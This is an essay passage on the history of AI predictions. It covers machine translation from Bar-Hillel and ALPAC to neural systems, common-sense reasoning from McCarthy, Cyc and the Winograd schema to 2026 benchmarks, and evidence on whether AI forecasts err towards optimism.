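Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded to this argument by asking why one couldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody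 had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

Finally, he addressed the objection that such sentences might be rare. He accepted that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes turn up, and nobody can predict where, a person will have to check everything the machine produces to make it as good as a human translation.

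Most of this is convincing. The sentence does need knowledge of the world, and the programs of 1960 had none. The weak step is about the encyclopaedia. The example of the chairs shows that nobody could supply the knowledge as a list of facts, but it doesn't show that a machine could never acquire it in some other way. Bar-Hillel conceded that one could imagine a machine making these inferences. He had established only that nobody knew how to build one, which supports the phrase he used in the appendix, "not in the foreseeable future". In the main survey, however, he said he had an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

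### Tens of thousands down to eighty

Bar-Hillel also explained in the survey why experienced people had believed that success was near. In the early years, researchers had solved a large number of problems fairly quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But Bar-Hillel wrote that the solved problems were "just the simplest ones", while the few that remained were very hard. Treating an early success as evidence that the remaining work will go the same way is now known as the first-step fallacy.

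A calculation in the appendix shows how counting possible translations could encourage this mistake. A twenty-word Russian sentence in which many words have several English translations might have 30,000 possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated 99.7% of the original 30,000, so the job looks almost done.

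But a fifth of the words are still undecided, and picking among the 81 at random would hardly ever get the whole sentence right. The four words left are also likely to be ones that no available rule can settle. Bar-Hillel thought that the best methods of the day left five or six such words, not four. He compared this with what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a team has done 80% of a task, the last 20% will take a quarter as much effort as it has already spent. He expected the last 20% to take many times as much, with a few per cent remaining out of reach whatever anyone did.

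### What the government got for its money

By 1964 the American agencies that had funded most of this research wanted to know whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is mostly about the practicalities of translating Russian scientific writing into English, and it found that people did this better than machines on nearly every measure.

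The Air Force had the largest operation, a computer in Ohio that translated about 100,000 words of Russian a day. Including correction by human editors, this cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used part-time translators working at home, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. English needs more words than Russian to convey the same thing, so the gap between $36 and $16 is a little smaller than it looks, but the $36 did not include overheads or the cost of the computer.

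Most of the money was spent after the machine had finished. Editing accounted for 31% of the cost, and assembling the final document, with its figures and equations, for another 40%. The average document spent 109 days in the system, and even urgent ones took 44. The Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

Nor did the editing fully repair the text. In one study, American readers answered questions about Russian papers in different kinds of translation. This is how they did compared with readers of ordinary human translations:

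| Version they read | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, straight from the machine | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, straight from the machine | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

These results count against Bar-Hillel's forecast as well as Dostert's. Bar-Hillel thought full automation was hopeless, but he said that centres where a machine did part of the work and an editor finished it had "a serious chance of becoming a practical reality" fairly soon. The Air Force had built one, and it was slower than the alternatives and more expensive than most of them. Bar-Hillel had also thought that a machine for reading print would cut costs substantially. But preparing the text for the computer made up only 11% of the Air Force's costs, so a print reader wouldn't have saved much.

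ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One of them, essentially Georgetown's, translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets", since the Russian name for the animal literally means something like that. The Air Force's program produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author had meant cells of different tissues, though a biologist would never think of cages in that sentence. Another gave the reader strings of options such as "on/in/at/to". Many of these are the same kind of mistake as taking the pen that holds a toy box to be a fountain pen.

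The committee then invited readers to compare these passages with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the earlier samples were "more readable than the later ones", despite the ten years of research in between.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this comparison was unfair. The later systems were translating general scientific text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. The 1954 program could translate only a restricted set of sentences, and its builders had designed it for exactly those. He is right that the comparison doesn't show whether the field progressed between 1954 and 1964. It had progressed a good deal, since the 1954 program could not have attempted the biology article at all. ALPAC's members did describe the early samples as "simple or selected text" and called them "deceptively encouraging". The comparison still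 shows how little anyone should have concluded from the 1954 demonstration.

The amount spent is also in some doubt. ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins calculated that American research on machine translation itself probably received closer to $12–13 million. ALPAC's figure included about $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that few people considered machine translation, and large military grants that partly paid for computer equipment.

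The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and recommended funding research on language and tools to help human translators. Most American funding for machine translation disappeared for about twenty years. But the committee did not call machine translation impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day. He thought it would require basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would find it.

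### Weather reports, parliaments and the web

The first lasting successes came from narrowing the problem. From the 1970s, a system called Meteo translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasters use a small vocabulary and the same few kinds of sentence, so rules could cover nearly everything they wrote. Xerox had its technical authors write in a restricted form of English that the translation program Systran could handle reliably. In both cases, people limited the text to what rules handle well, much as factory engineers control the lighting for their cameras.

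General text remained too hard for machine translation. In the 1990s, Hutchins surveyed the field in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* and found that people still had to revise the output of every commercial system before it could be published. He also noticed that researchers kept repeating the mistake of 1954. They tested new theories of language on small samples and announced a solution, but nearly every theory did less well on a larger scale.

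The approach that eventually worked began with a group at IBM in the late 1980s. Instead of writing rules, they collected millions of sentences that people had already translated, many of them from the records of the Canadian parliament, and had a computer count which words and phrases went with which. To translate an English sentence *e* into French, a program of this kind looks for the French sentence *f* that makes the following product as large as possible:

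P(f) × P(e | f)

P(*f*) is how likely the sentence is to occur in French, which the program estimates from a large quantity of French text. P(*e* | *f*) is how likely the English sentence is as a translation of it, which the program estimates from the paired sentences. In the example of John's toy box, "pen" could be translated as *parc* (a playpen) or *stylo* (a writing pen), so P(*e* | *f*) may not decide between them. But people write about boxes in a *parc*, which also means a park, more often than about boxes in a *stylo*, so P(*f*) can lead the program to the right choice. The program has no entry for the size of a toy box, but some of that knowledge is reflected in the text it uses.

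Bar-Hillel had warned against letting a machine decide on "purely frequential reasons", and for some time his caution looked justified. The statistical systems mostly counted short runs of words, so they missed clues to the right translation that were further away. Google Translate, which worked this way from 2006, was useful for getting the gist of a web page but often clumsy or wrong in the details.

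The next large improvement came from neural networks. A translation network takes in a whole sentence and produces the translation one word at a time. It learns from examples by gradually adjusting its weights, as a language model does. Google began moving its translation service to such networks in 2016. The following year, its researchers published the transformer, a new design on which today's large language models are based, and tested it mainly on translation.

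In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached human parity, meaning that bilingual judges scored its sentences about as highly as those of professional translators. Other researchers soon showed that this result depended on judging sentences one at a time. When professional translators compared whole articles, they preferred the human versions, because the machine was worse at keeping names and references consistent from one sentence to the next.

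General-purpose language models have since closed much of that gap, because they can process a long document at once. In 2025 the organisers of WMT, the field's annual competition, looked for harder passages because the usual ones had become too easy for the best systems. For ordinary text in widely used languages, judges now often rate the best machine translations as highly as professional ones. The leading models of 2026 easily translate "pen" as "playpen" in the example about John's toy box. Translations are still much worse for languages with little published text.

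### When did it start to work?

If machine translation counts as a success once specialists could get some use out of rough English, the Air Force reached that point in early 1964, about five years after the later of Dostert's two dates. If the output had to be good enough to use in one narrow field with little correction, success came in the 1970s, and he was wrong by nearly twenty years. If it had to match a qualified translator on ordinary text, he was wrong by about sixty. His phrase "important functional areas" is loose enough to allow any of these standards.

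Bar-Hillel was much clearer about his standard, so his error is easier to see. His benchmark was an average qualified translator, and machines now meet it for a great deal of everyday text, about sixty years after he ruled this out "altogether". He was right that the machine would need to know about the world and that nobody could write all of that knowledge down. He didn't consider that a machine might pick it up from an enormous quantity of ordinary writing. It is hard to blame him for this, because in 1960 neither the writing in electronic form nor the computers to process it existed. But his error does show that being unable to imagine how to do something is weak evidence that it can't be done. Yngve, who was confident that machine translation would happen but declined to say when, probably made the best forecast of the period.

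One of Bar-Hillel's warnings has held up better than his prediction. Some groups in the 1950s hoped to settle for smooth translations that were right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers would have few clues about which sentences were wrong and might act on one of those. He preferred a machine whose output showed where it was uncertain. A reader who came across the maritime piglets in 1964 knew that something had gone wrong and could ask a Russian speaker. When a modern system mistranslates a sentence, it usually produces a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Hospitals and courts therefore still have good reason to pay a qualified person to check translations, even though most sentences will need no correction.

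## Why did common-sense reasoning resist for so long?

Understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen required only a small piece of common sense, that a toy box won't fit inside a fountain pen. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and places that nearly everyone has but few people write down. In 1959, a year before Bar-Hillel published his argument, John McCarthy had proposed a way to give such knowledge to a machine.

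### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense*. It would store everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce what follows from them. People could improve the program by telling it things instead of rewriting it.

In his example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts about where things are:

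at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

The program is also given the facts that a person can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county. One rule allows a person to walk between any two places in a walkable area. A similar rule covers driving, but only for someone who is at the car. The desk and the car are both at home, so the man can walk from one to the other. Home is in the county, so the car is too, and from there he can drive to the airport. The program therefore concludes that he should begin by walking from the desk to the car, written as do(go(desk, car, walking)).

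When McCarthy presented the paper, Bar-Hillel said it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" (*Discussion of the Paper*). He pointed out that the conclusion didn't follow. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight, and the answer would depend on the time and the distance. He said McCarthy would have to increase the argument's complexity "by many orders of magnitude" to make it sound. Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that mattered.

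McCarthy had an answer to part of this. If a county has 100 known places, there are 9,900 separate facts of the form "one can drive from A to B", and nobody has memorised them. A single rule covers them all, so a machine that can deduce needs to store far fewer facts. He agreed that a practical program would need a more complex model than his, but he thought his small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the complexity would be easy to add once they were solved.

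This was a forecast, although McCarthy put no date on it. Papert relied on much the same forecast when he began with bricks, and so did Garvin when he left the missing translation rules for later.

### What an action leaves alone

One conceptual difficulty was that people take for granted in daily life that an action leaves most things unchanged, but a logical proof needs this stated. Suppose a program has one rule for moving blocks and another for painting them. If somebody paints a red block blue, the program can't prove that the block is still where it was, because the painting rule covers only colour.

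McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. McCarthy later defined it, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), as the problem of how to avoid having to state everything that an action doesn't change. He and Hayes had run into it while trying to prove that a man with a telephone and a phone book could start a conversation with someone by looking up the number and dialing it. Their proof failed because nothing in it guaranteed that the man still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

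They could add both facts by hand, but the additions multiply. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a program may need up to *m* × *n* statements about what stays the same. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 statements.

The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays as it is unless an action is known to change it. Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy and others therefore developed new logics that could, but these had surprising faults. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Fred should die, but the new logics also allowed a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. Each story contains exactly one departure from "everything stays as it is" (Fred's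 death in the first, the unloading in the second), so the rule gave no reason to prefer the sensible one.

By the early 1990s logicians had good solutions to the technical frame problem, at least for small worlds in which somebody has listed every action and its effects. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes this problem from a harder philosophical one. When something happens, people reconsider the few beliefs it might affect and ignore the rest, apparently without checking them all. Nobody could write a rule for this. The philosophical problem is close to what Bar-Hillel had asked about in the discussion of McCarthy's paper.

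### Thirty million statements

Even a perfect logic would have needed common-sense knowledge to reason with. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write that knowledge down by hand. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

Cyc's staff read encyclopedia articles for what the writers had assumed every reader already knew, not just for the facts they stated. They recorded, for example, that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat expected the first phase to take about ten years and hoped Cyc would then know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

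According to a widely repeated report, Lenat estimated in 1986 that finishing Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 1990, he and his colleagues were putting the figure at about 100 million statements, 400 times as many. In a 1995 progress report, Lenat wrote that the project had taken 100 person-years so far and that about a million statements had been entered by hand. In a 2025 history of Cyc, Yuxi Liu put the totals after forty years at 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

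| | Statements | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's 1986 estimate for the finished system | 250,000 | 350 |
| Entered by 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 |
| Total in Liu's 2025 history | about 30 million | about 2,000 |

The units aren't quite the same, since a rule usually covers more than a single fact does, but the table suggests that Lenat underestimated how much there was to know. By 1995 his staff had written four times as many statements as he had thought he needed, with less than a third of the effort he had expected, and Cyc still wasn't close to finished.

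The entries also interfered with one another. In a well-known episode, Cyc already had an entry saying that people contain no electrical parts when the staff added that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc treated Fred-while-shaving as a thing with an electrical part and generated a question about whether he was still a person. General statements about the world have exceptions like this, and people seldom think of them until one comes up. The staff eventually stopped trying to make all of Cyc consistent and divided it into thousands of separate contexts, so that vampires could exist in novels but not in the real world.

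When asked for pictures of strong and adventurous people, Cyc could find one captioned "a man climbing a cliff" and show the reasoning behind the match. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help researchers search patient records. But when Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, he soon found that most were well beyond it. Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mainly by reading.

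*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* mentions that critics have often attacked Cyc harshly for using huge resources with unimpressive results. Its defenders could reply that it was useful in some narrow jobs, and that it has advantages over chatbots because a person can check its every step. Its makers published few results on public tests, so it is hard to say how much common sense Cyc gained from its 30 million statements, but it did not gain the general-purpose understanding that Lenat had promised.

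### The trophy and the suitcase

While Cyc was growing, other researchers wanted a better way to measure common sense. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test made of sentence pairs like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The test taker has to work out what "it" refers to. In the first sentence it is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. (The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in 1972.)

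Levesque and colleagues had good reasons for thinking that a program couldn't pass without understanding the sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, which changes the answer. A trick such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" gives the same answer to both, so it is right exactly half the time. The designers also tried to exclude words that go naturally with only one of the nouns. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was "going so fast", they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, since racecars and speed often appear together in print. They thought that after such precautions even an enormous collection of text "would likely not help much".

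They expected the winner to come from McCarthy's tradition, with knowledge written in a formal language and procedures for reasoning about it. They called this "the most likely path to success" but added that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

Early programs did poorly at common-sense reasoning. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge's only competition, held in 2016, in which six programs tried to work out what the pronouns in 60 passages referred to. The best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on knowledge entered by hand, but their makers had entered only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than guessing on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no program beat chance on the original collection of 285 sentences until 2018,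 when one scored only 57.1%.

A year later the test was nearly beaten. In May 2019 Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on 273 of the sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people. Both teams used language models that had learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. Such a model can take the test almost directly, because researchers can replace "it" with a gap and compare the probabilities the model gives to "the trophy" and "the suitcase". The November team also gave its model extra training on about 44,000 similar problems, most of lower quality, written by paid online workers. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% without this extra training.

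### Did the programs pass, or did the test fail?

Two of the test's three designers, Davis and Morgenstern, later joined Kocijan and others in writing a paper on its defeat. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

Some of their evidence is about flaws in the questions. In one sentence, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can work out that "it" is the roof just by associating "repaired" with roofs. Other researchers found shortcuts of this kind in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%). But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so the shortcuts can't explain a score of 90%. Stronger evidence came from a team led by Yanai Elazar, who tightened the marking and tried to remove other hidden clues and the effects of special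 training. Existing models' scores then dropped significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues also admit that they wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this narrow kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding.

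This is why a score of 90% in 2019 was weak evidence of common sense. The models may still have learned something about trophies and suitcases. When many sentences have the same logic and different nouns, a program that predicts missing words well will probably have to pick up something about which things fit inside which. Kocijan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a better test would be to have a machine read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. The leading models now do both routinely.

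Unlike McCarthy and Lenat, the designers overestimated the difficulty. They thought the test was far beyond the methods of 2012, especially statistical ones, but AI systems passed it seven years later.

### Easy questions in 2026

A good model can still fail an easy question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 such questions, including "Should I walk or drive my rental car to the return lot?", which is very close to McCarthy's example from 67 years earlier. A person sees at once that the car has to get there too. Tang tested eight leading models in the spring and reported that such models routinely failed questions that anyone could answer in seconds. Newer models have since replaced those eight.

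The most careful measurement so far is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which let the researchers check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

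The five best models could answer all the questions, but not dependably. On a single try, they answered between 96% and 98% correctly, and all five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right on every try and all four variants, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

Compounding errors explain part of the fall from 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result still matters to anyone who wants to let a model work unsupervised, because a job usually consists of many easy steps.

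However, the questions aren't a fair sample of everyday life. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Models probably do better on the easy questions people actually ask. The set also has very few questions about common sense as McCarthy understood it. Of the 544 questions, only 16 belong to the category for common-sense and physical reasoning, and another eight deal with cause and effect.

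Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The easiest things for people can be the hardest for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of everyday seeing, had 2,876 questions, and eight models failed on 16% of them in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added after that result, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but it did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colours.

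People aren't perfectly dependable either. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell how a scene changes when an object moves, for example which things are now closest together. People got 87% of the questions about such relations right, and GPT-6 Astra got 94%. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people got 71% and GPT-6 Astra got 86%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. The people's mistakes came mainly from answering as if nothing had moved. They too readily assumed that things stay as they are, which McCarthy and Hayes had struggled to make a program assume. They were right 84% of the time when the movement made no difference to the answer, and 68.5% when it did.

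### Solved on average

Common sense in text is now largely solved on average. A leading model can plan the trip to the airport in McCarthy's example, accounting for the taxi, the traffic and the possibility of cancelling the flight, as Bar-Hillel said the 1959 program would need to. This came at least 25 years later than Lenat had hoped, and by a method neither he nor McCarthy had planned. The models acquired most of their knowledge from ordinary writing, so nobody had to list the exceptions about electric razors or state that a phone is still there after its owner has looked up a number.

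For the same reason, nobody has a list of what the models know that they could check for gaps. In Cyc, an engineer could look for an entry about peanut butter. With a language model, the only simple way to find out is to ask, and a model that answers one question correctly may still get a slightly different one wrong.

As with machine vision, some jobs can tolerate occasional mistakes and others can't. A household robot might make 1,000 easy judgements a day, such as whether a pan is still hot. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it will still make about one mistake a day, and one of those mistakes could eventually be handing a hot pan to a child.

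## Do AI forecasts usually err towards optimism?

Forecasts about AI have gone wrong in both directions. Early public forecasts were mostly too optimistic, but surveys of researchers have been more balanced, and since 2021 many forecasts have underestimated the speed of progress in language and mathematics. Vision, translation and common sense are well-known cases largely because people got them so badly wrong. A researcher who correctly predicted slow progress in 1960 would have attracted less attention.

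According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, in most arguments about whether forecasting works, each side lists a few forecasts that support its view, either ones that look prescient or ones that failed. (Open Philanthropy is a foundation that makes grants, partly to reduce risks from AI.) To find out whether AI forecasts are usually too optimistic, we need forecasts that somebody collected without regard to how they turned out.

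### What the pioneers really predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973.

Some forecasts from those years were as overoptimistic as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was about 1994. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

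Other forecasts look worse when quoted out of context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", which people often quote as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. He went on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of problem, and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The forecast was still too optimistic, because Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of the work, and in 1980 they weren't.

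The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. The three-year limit that Minsky and Papert put on their vision milestones in 1973 is much better evidence of Minsky's optimism, because they wrote it themselves.

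The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also on the panel and suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function that anyone could describe. This description fits neural networks fairly well and helps explain why researchers now struggle to interpret them.

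Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications didn't say how soon human-level AI would arrive, so there is little record of what the researchers expected. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. He thinks the second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn of the disappointment that might follow.

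### A poll from 1972

One early survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human:

| Estimate | Share of answers | Latest date |
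|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The answers in the first two rows, 59% of the total, were too optimistic. But the median answer, 50 years, was longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which was usually 30 to 40 years (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). By 1972, then, researchers were no more optimistic than their successors, despite the field's reputation for early optimism.

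They were also less optimistic than the people who made public statements. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, looks at six public predictions from before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the full collection they came from. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64.

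The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen 50. Still, the poll's more than sixty responses are a better guide to opinion in the field than six statements that people chose to make in public.

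### Why hasty forecasts are easier to find

Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a better reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several examples of this bias towards early dates. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. A reader who collects predictions from these books will find only the early ones.

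People who collect AI forecasts can add to the optimistic bias by leaving out pessimistic ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which checks whether it can be mistaken for a human in conversation. The collectors of one set of forecasts recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but ignored Kapor's "no".

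People also tend to enter a field because they have high hopes for it. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median forecaster working on general AI was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher working on something else.

AI Impacts estimated the combined effect of the publication biases by comparing public statements with surveys. Very roughly, the statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than the surveys did. That gap is enough to make the field look more optimistic than it was, but far too small to explain the errors about cups and translation, which were 46 and about 60 years.

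Even a complete record can mislead if we look only at the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict human-level AI, one of them in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011 it still hasn't arrived, and six of the twelve predictions have failed:

| Made in | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1990 | failed | failed | still open |
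| 2000 | failed | still open | still open |
| 2010 | still open | still open | still open |

Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Predictions with short horizons can be proved wrong sooner, so anyone who studies only the known failures will conclude that forecasters expected AI sooner than they really did.

The best-known statistical study of AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Among these, 34% of the 62 expert predictions and 39% of the 33 non-expert ones put it 16 to 25 years away. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest, found much the same spread, and concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

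Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters had learned little, because failed predictions had the same spread as the whole collection. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions should be shorter than average, as they are in the table, so the same spread would mean that forecasters had changed over time. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found them very similar. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right about recent forecasters, but their comparison doesn't show it.

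Their finding that experts did no better than amateurs doesn't depend on that comparison, but it does depend on whose predictions were in the database. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five famous predictions in detail. This is a good way to learn how people argue about the future of AI, but famous cases can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail.

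### What happened when somebody asked the researchers

Surveys avoid much of this bias, because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers who had published at two leading conferences predicted when AI would be able to do various things. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied.

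In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked researchers' forecasts for 32 AI milestones. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast, and six had arrived later or were overdue. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and this was the only result outside the range that researchers had been 90% sure of. The forecasts therefore showed no clear bias in either direction.

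Whether a forecast looks accurate depends on how one combines the researchers' answers. Alexander used the median answer for each milestone, which gave 2023 for writing a high-school history essay, and he judged this exactly right. Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently and reported 2026, which would make the same researchers' forecast three years too late.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so when Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023, he could show that a forecast was too slow, but not that it was too fast. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none later, which made the forecasts look very inaccurate this time. Studying failed predictions creates the opposite bias.

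Even allowing for that, the panel did badly. Researchers had also given dates by which they saw only a 10% chance of success. If those dates were sound, about 10% of the milestones should arrive before them. Three of the nine early arrivals had happened before the survey, and asking about them may have confused respondents. Excluding them leaves 29 milestones, of which about three should ever arrive before their 10% dates. At least five did within a year, but most of those arrived together with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so this was closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

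The answers also changed with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. Overall, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year also put machines that could do every task 34 years away, compared with 17 for those who gave a year for a fixed probability.

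Because these answers are so unstable, any single date may not mean much. Alexander suspects that many people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if people had kept giving the same number of years.

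### Do practised forecasters do better?

In forecasting tournaments, people predict precisely defined events and get a score when the result is known. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed one that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of the tournament's 111 questions about AI, 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

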